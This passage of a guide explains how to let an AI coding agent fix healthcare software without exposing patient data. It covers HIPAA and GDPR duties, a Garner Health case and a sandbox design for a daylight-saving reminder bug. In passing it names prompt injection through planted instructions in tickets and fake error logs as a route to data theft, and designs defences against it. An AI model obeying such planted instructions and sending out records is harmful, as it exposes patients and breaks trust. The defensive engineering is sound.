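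An expert might approve records that keep more detail, such as ones with all of a patient's dates shifted by the same random number of days. But the shift could hide a bug that occurs only when the clocks change. HHS also warns that both methods leave a very small risk of identification.

Synthetic records are usually better for coding. A program that generates them from only the database's structure uses no real patient's data and can produce whatever dates a test needs. A model trained on real patients' records can reproduce parts of them, so the company should assess records from such a model as it would de-identified ones.

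### The GDPR and breach deadlines

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats health data as a special category. Article 9 prohibits processing it unless an exception applies, such as the provision of health care or the patient's explicit consent. Article 5 requires data minimisation, which resembles HIPAA's minimum necessary standard but has no exemption for treatment.

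A company that runs software for clinics is usually a "processor" that acts on their instructions. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, it needs the clinics' authorisation before it brings in another processor, such as a model provider that receives patient data. Depending on the contracts, the company may have to notify every clinic before it gives a coding agent access to its data. If the provider handles the data outside the EU, rules on international transfers also apply. The GDPR has no equivalent of HIPAA's Safe Harbor, and records that use codes instead of names are still personal data for a company that can reverse the codes.

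Under Article 33, the clinic, as the organisation responsible for the data, must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It can supply details in stages. The software company must tell the clinic about a breach without undue delay, and the clinic must also tell patients if the risk to them is high. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to the authority only for high-risk breaches, so a company should check the current text when it writes its response plan.

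HIPAA allows more time. HHS's *Breach Notification Rule* requires covered entities to notify patients without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 days after discovering the breach. A business associate has the same 60-day limit for notifying the covered entity. If the breach affects 500 people or more, the covered entity must also notify HHS within 60 days. If it affects more than 500 residents of one state, the covered entity must notify local media by the same deadline.

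Under HIPAA, an impermissible disclosure counts as a breach unless the company can show a low probability that the information was compromised. The company's risk assessment has to consider what the information was, who received it, whether they acquired or viewed it, and how far the company has reduced the risk. Sending patient data to a model provider without an agreement could count as a breach, even if no attacker was involved.

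Good logs can greatly reduce the number of patients who must be notified after a breach. Suppose an attacker steals a token that can open 12,000 patients' records. If the logs prove that the attacker copied only 40 of those records, 40 patients need a letter; otherwise, all 12,000 may need one. Encrypting the database may not remove the duty to notify, because that duty covers readable information and the agent reads records after the database has decrypted them.

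A sandbox helps with some of these duties and leaves others untouched:

| Duty | What a sandbox contributes | What the company still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum necessary; data minimisation | Keeps records out of the agent's reach | Decide who needs which data, and write it down |
| Access control | Enforces narrow rights for the agent | Grant, review and withdraw those rights |
| Audit controls | Helps record commands and connections | Log access in the database, and have someone read the logs |
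| Agreements with providers | Nothing | Sign them before patient data reaches a model |
| De-identification | Nothing | Remove identifiers before the data enters the sandbox |
| A legal ground under the GDPR | Nothing | Establish one with the clinics |
| Breach notification | Blocks some leaks and helps show what left | Assess the incident and notify people on time |

### Auto mode at Garner Health

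Garner Health, an American healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees in February 2026. According to Vorwerck, the company connected the agent to its core systems, including Salesforce for customer records, Zendesk for support tickets and Snowflake for stored data. Garner encourages employees to spend about two hours a week automating repetitive parts of their jobs. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering, uses auto mode in every session, as do most of his colleagues.

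Garner Health's *Meet Garner Assistant and Garner Research Agent* describes the company's claims database, which has more than 60 billion medical records from 320 million patients. Vorwerck doesn't say whether Claude Code can reach that database.

Magnussen's only change to auto mode's defaults was to stop it from approving actions that communicate with other people, such as Slack messages and emails, because he doesn't like Claude acting on his behalf with another person. The change also helps prevent leaks, since messages are an obvious way for data to leak from an agent that reads both support tickets and stored data. Web requests and code uploads would still need their own limits.

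Garner also gives its engineers a standard workflow, in which the agent researches a task, saves context files to the repository, challenges its own assumptions and then writes the code. It stops to ask a person only when it can't find information it needs. Magnussen says letting everyone build their own workflows without telemetry "would be very dangerous". Standard workflows make unusual behaviour easier to notice, but the saved context files need checking because an agent could copy a patient's details from a ticket into one.

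This is a customer story from Anthropic, the vendor, which chose whom to feature. It includes no figures for leaks, blocked leaks or wrongly approved actions. It is reasonable evidence that a healthcare company can use auto mode widely and like it, but not that patient data would be safe at another company.

### Fixing an appointments bug overnight

Suppose a company runs appointment booking for clinics in several American states. After the clocks go back on 1 November, some patients get their reminders an hour early. An engineer wants a coding agent to fix the bug overnight.

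The issue tracker's tickets and the error logs contain both patient details and text written by strangers. Letting the agent use them and the repository through the engineer's account would be the quickest set-up, but the agent could then send data out through the tracker or the repository. The design below gives the agent only what it needs from each source. The times are rough guesses.

| Area | Choice | Cost in speed | Leak it prevents |
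|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Invented patients and appointments | A day to write the generator | Database records reaching an attacker or the model provider |
| Issue tracker | One ticket, rewritten by the engineer | 10 minutes per task; the agent can't search related tickets | Patient details in tickets; theft prompted by a planted instruction |
| Error logs | A summary with fixed fields | Half a day to write the script; some clues disappear | Patient details in logs; theft prompted by a fake error |
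| Files | A new virtual machine with only the latest code | Seconds to start; the agent can't study old changes | Real records in old commits or the engineer's home folder |
| Credentials | None inside the virtual machine | A day to set up; the agent can't check the live service | Theft of a key that opens the database |
| Network | Only the model provider and a package mirror, both through a proxy | A day to set up; a missing package waits until morning | Uploads to an attacker's server or account |
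| Approvals | Automatic review overnight; a person checks the code before upload | 15 minutes in the morning | Private data hidden in a code change |
| Logs | Full commands, results and connections | A few minutes of reading | None directly, but they show what left |

The generator creates 500 patients in four time zones, with appointments before and after the clock change. The tests use simulated text message and email services. The generator also gives patients phone numbers reserved for fiction and email addresses at example.com, so a real reminder sent by mistake reaches nobody. Before the first run, the engineer searches the existing test files for real records, because the generator can't remove them.

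The rewritten ticket says that reminders for appointments after 1 November arrive an hour early in some time zones. It leaves out the clinic, the patient and anything that a stranger wrote. The log script reduces 37 errors to one entry:

```json
{
  "error": "ReminderTimeMismatch",
  "function": "schedule_reminder",
  "version": "8.4.1",
  "time_zone": "US Central",
  "minutes_early": 60,
  "count": 37
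}
```

The script accepts only known error types and function names and discards message text. This would remove the instructions from a fake error like the one in the agentjacking attack. The script also merges time zones into broad groups, because a few zone names, such as America/Indiana/Knox, cover a single county.

The virtual machine has no route to the company's Git server, since an agent that can contact the server may be able to download old commits. When the agent finishes, a program outside the virtual machine collects the agent's changes and holds them until the engineer reviews them in the morning. The program then uploads them to a branch.

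The proxy holds the company's key for the model provider, as Anthropic recommends. It replaces whatever key a request carries with this one, which closes the route used in the Cowork incident. It can also read prompts before encrypting them for the provider. If every invented patient number starts with 999, the proxy can block any prompt containing a patient number that starts with something else. This would catch some overlooked real records, but not a name in free text.

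Some tools will fail in confusing ways. For example, Anthropic notes that the standard `fetch` function in Node.js, a common system for running web services, ignores proxy settings by default. This sandbox has no direct route out, so the request fails without leaking anything. In recent versions of Node.js, the team can fix this by setting `NODE_USE_ENV_PROXY=1`.

For approvals, the engineer writes the scope into the task: "Change only files in src/reminders and tests/reminders. Install packages only from the mirror. Stop if you find data that looks like a real patient's." Anthropic keeps manual approval as the default for organisations that use its HIPAA configuration, so an administrator may have to turn on auto mode. Turning it on is defensible here because a mistake by the reviewer could expose source code but should not expose patient data.

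Because the records are invented, the company can log the agent's work in full without creating a second store of patient data. It should still have an agreement with the model provider, in case a real record turns up in an old test file.

On these guesses, set-up takes three and a half working days, or 28 hours, and each task then takes 25 minutes of the engineer's time. Spread over 100 tasks, the set-up adds about 17 minutes to each, for a total of 42 minutes. That is a modest amount of time for a night of work by the agent, but the set-up is hard to justify for a single bug.

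### When the bug appears only with real records

Suppose the agent's fix works for every invented appointment, but the live service still sends some reminders early. The cause must be something in the real data that the generator didn't reproduce. The company needs to find out what it is, preferably without showing the agent any records.

The agent can write a query that counts the failures by possible cause, such as an empty time zone field or the way the appointment was created. An engineer who already has access to the live database reads the query, runs it and passes back only the counts. If all 37 failures involve appointments imported without a time zone from an old booking system, the engineer adds appointments of that kind to the generator, and the agent can continue. This takes perhaps an hour, but the agent may have to wait overnight for it.

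Even counts can reveal something about a patient if a group contains only one or two people, so the engineer should combine small groups. The agent shouldn't be able to run count queries itself, because a long series of narrow queries could reconstruct a patient's record.

If the counts don't explain the bug, the engineer can look at a failing record and invent one with the same technical features, such as an unusually long name or two bookings at the same minute. Changing only the patient's name wouldn't be enough, because other details can identify the patient. HHS gives the example of a record that lists the patient's occupation as former president of the state university, which would identify the person almost immediately.

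Sometimes nobody can work out which feature matters, and the agent has to read real records. The company should then run a separate session with different rules:

- **Data:** The agent gets ten of the failing appointments, with only the time, the time zone and the source of the booking. Free-text notes stay out because they can identify patients, and because a patient or a stranger may have typed an instruction into one.
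- **Files:** The session runs in a new virtual machine. The company deletes it afterwards, including the saved conversation, which contains every record the agent read.
- **Credentials:** The agent requests the records through a tool that runs outside the virtual machine, so it never holds a database password. The tool has its own account and can return only those ten appointments.
- **Network:** The agent can contact only the model provider, under a signed agreement that covers this product. In the EU, the clinics must have authorised the provider. A model on the company's own servers would keep the records in-house, though it may be less capable.
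- **Approvals:** The engineer stays at the keyboard, approves each request for records and checks everything that leaves the session.
- **Logs:** The company records which appointments the agent opened and why, but leaves out their contents.

This session could take half a working day and can't run overnight. Its only output should be a description of the fault in the engineer's own words, which the overnight agent can use with new invented records. The engineer already has permission to see the records, so for a bug like this one it may be quicker for them to find the cause alone and leave the repair to the agent.
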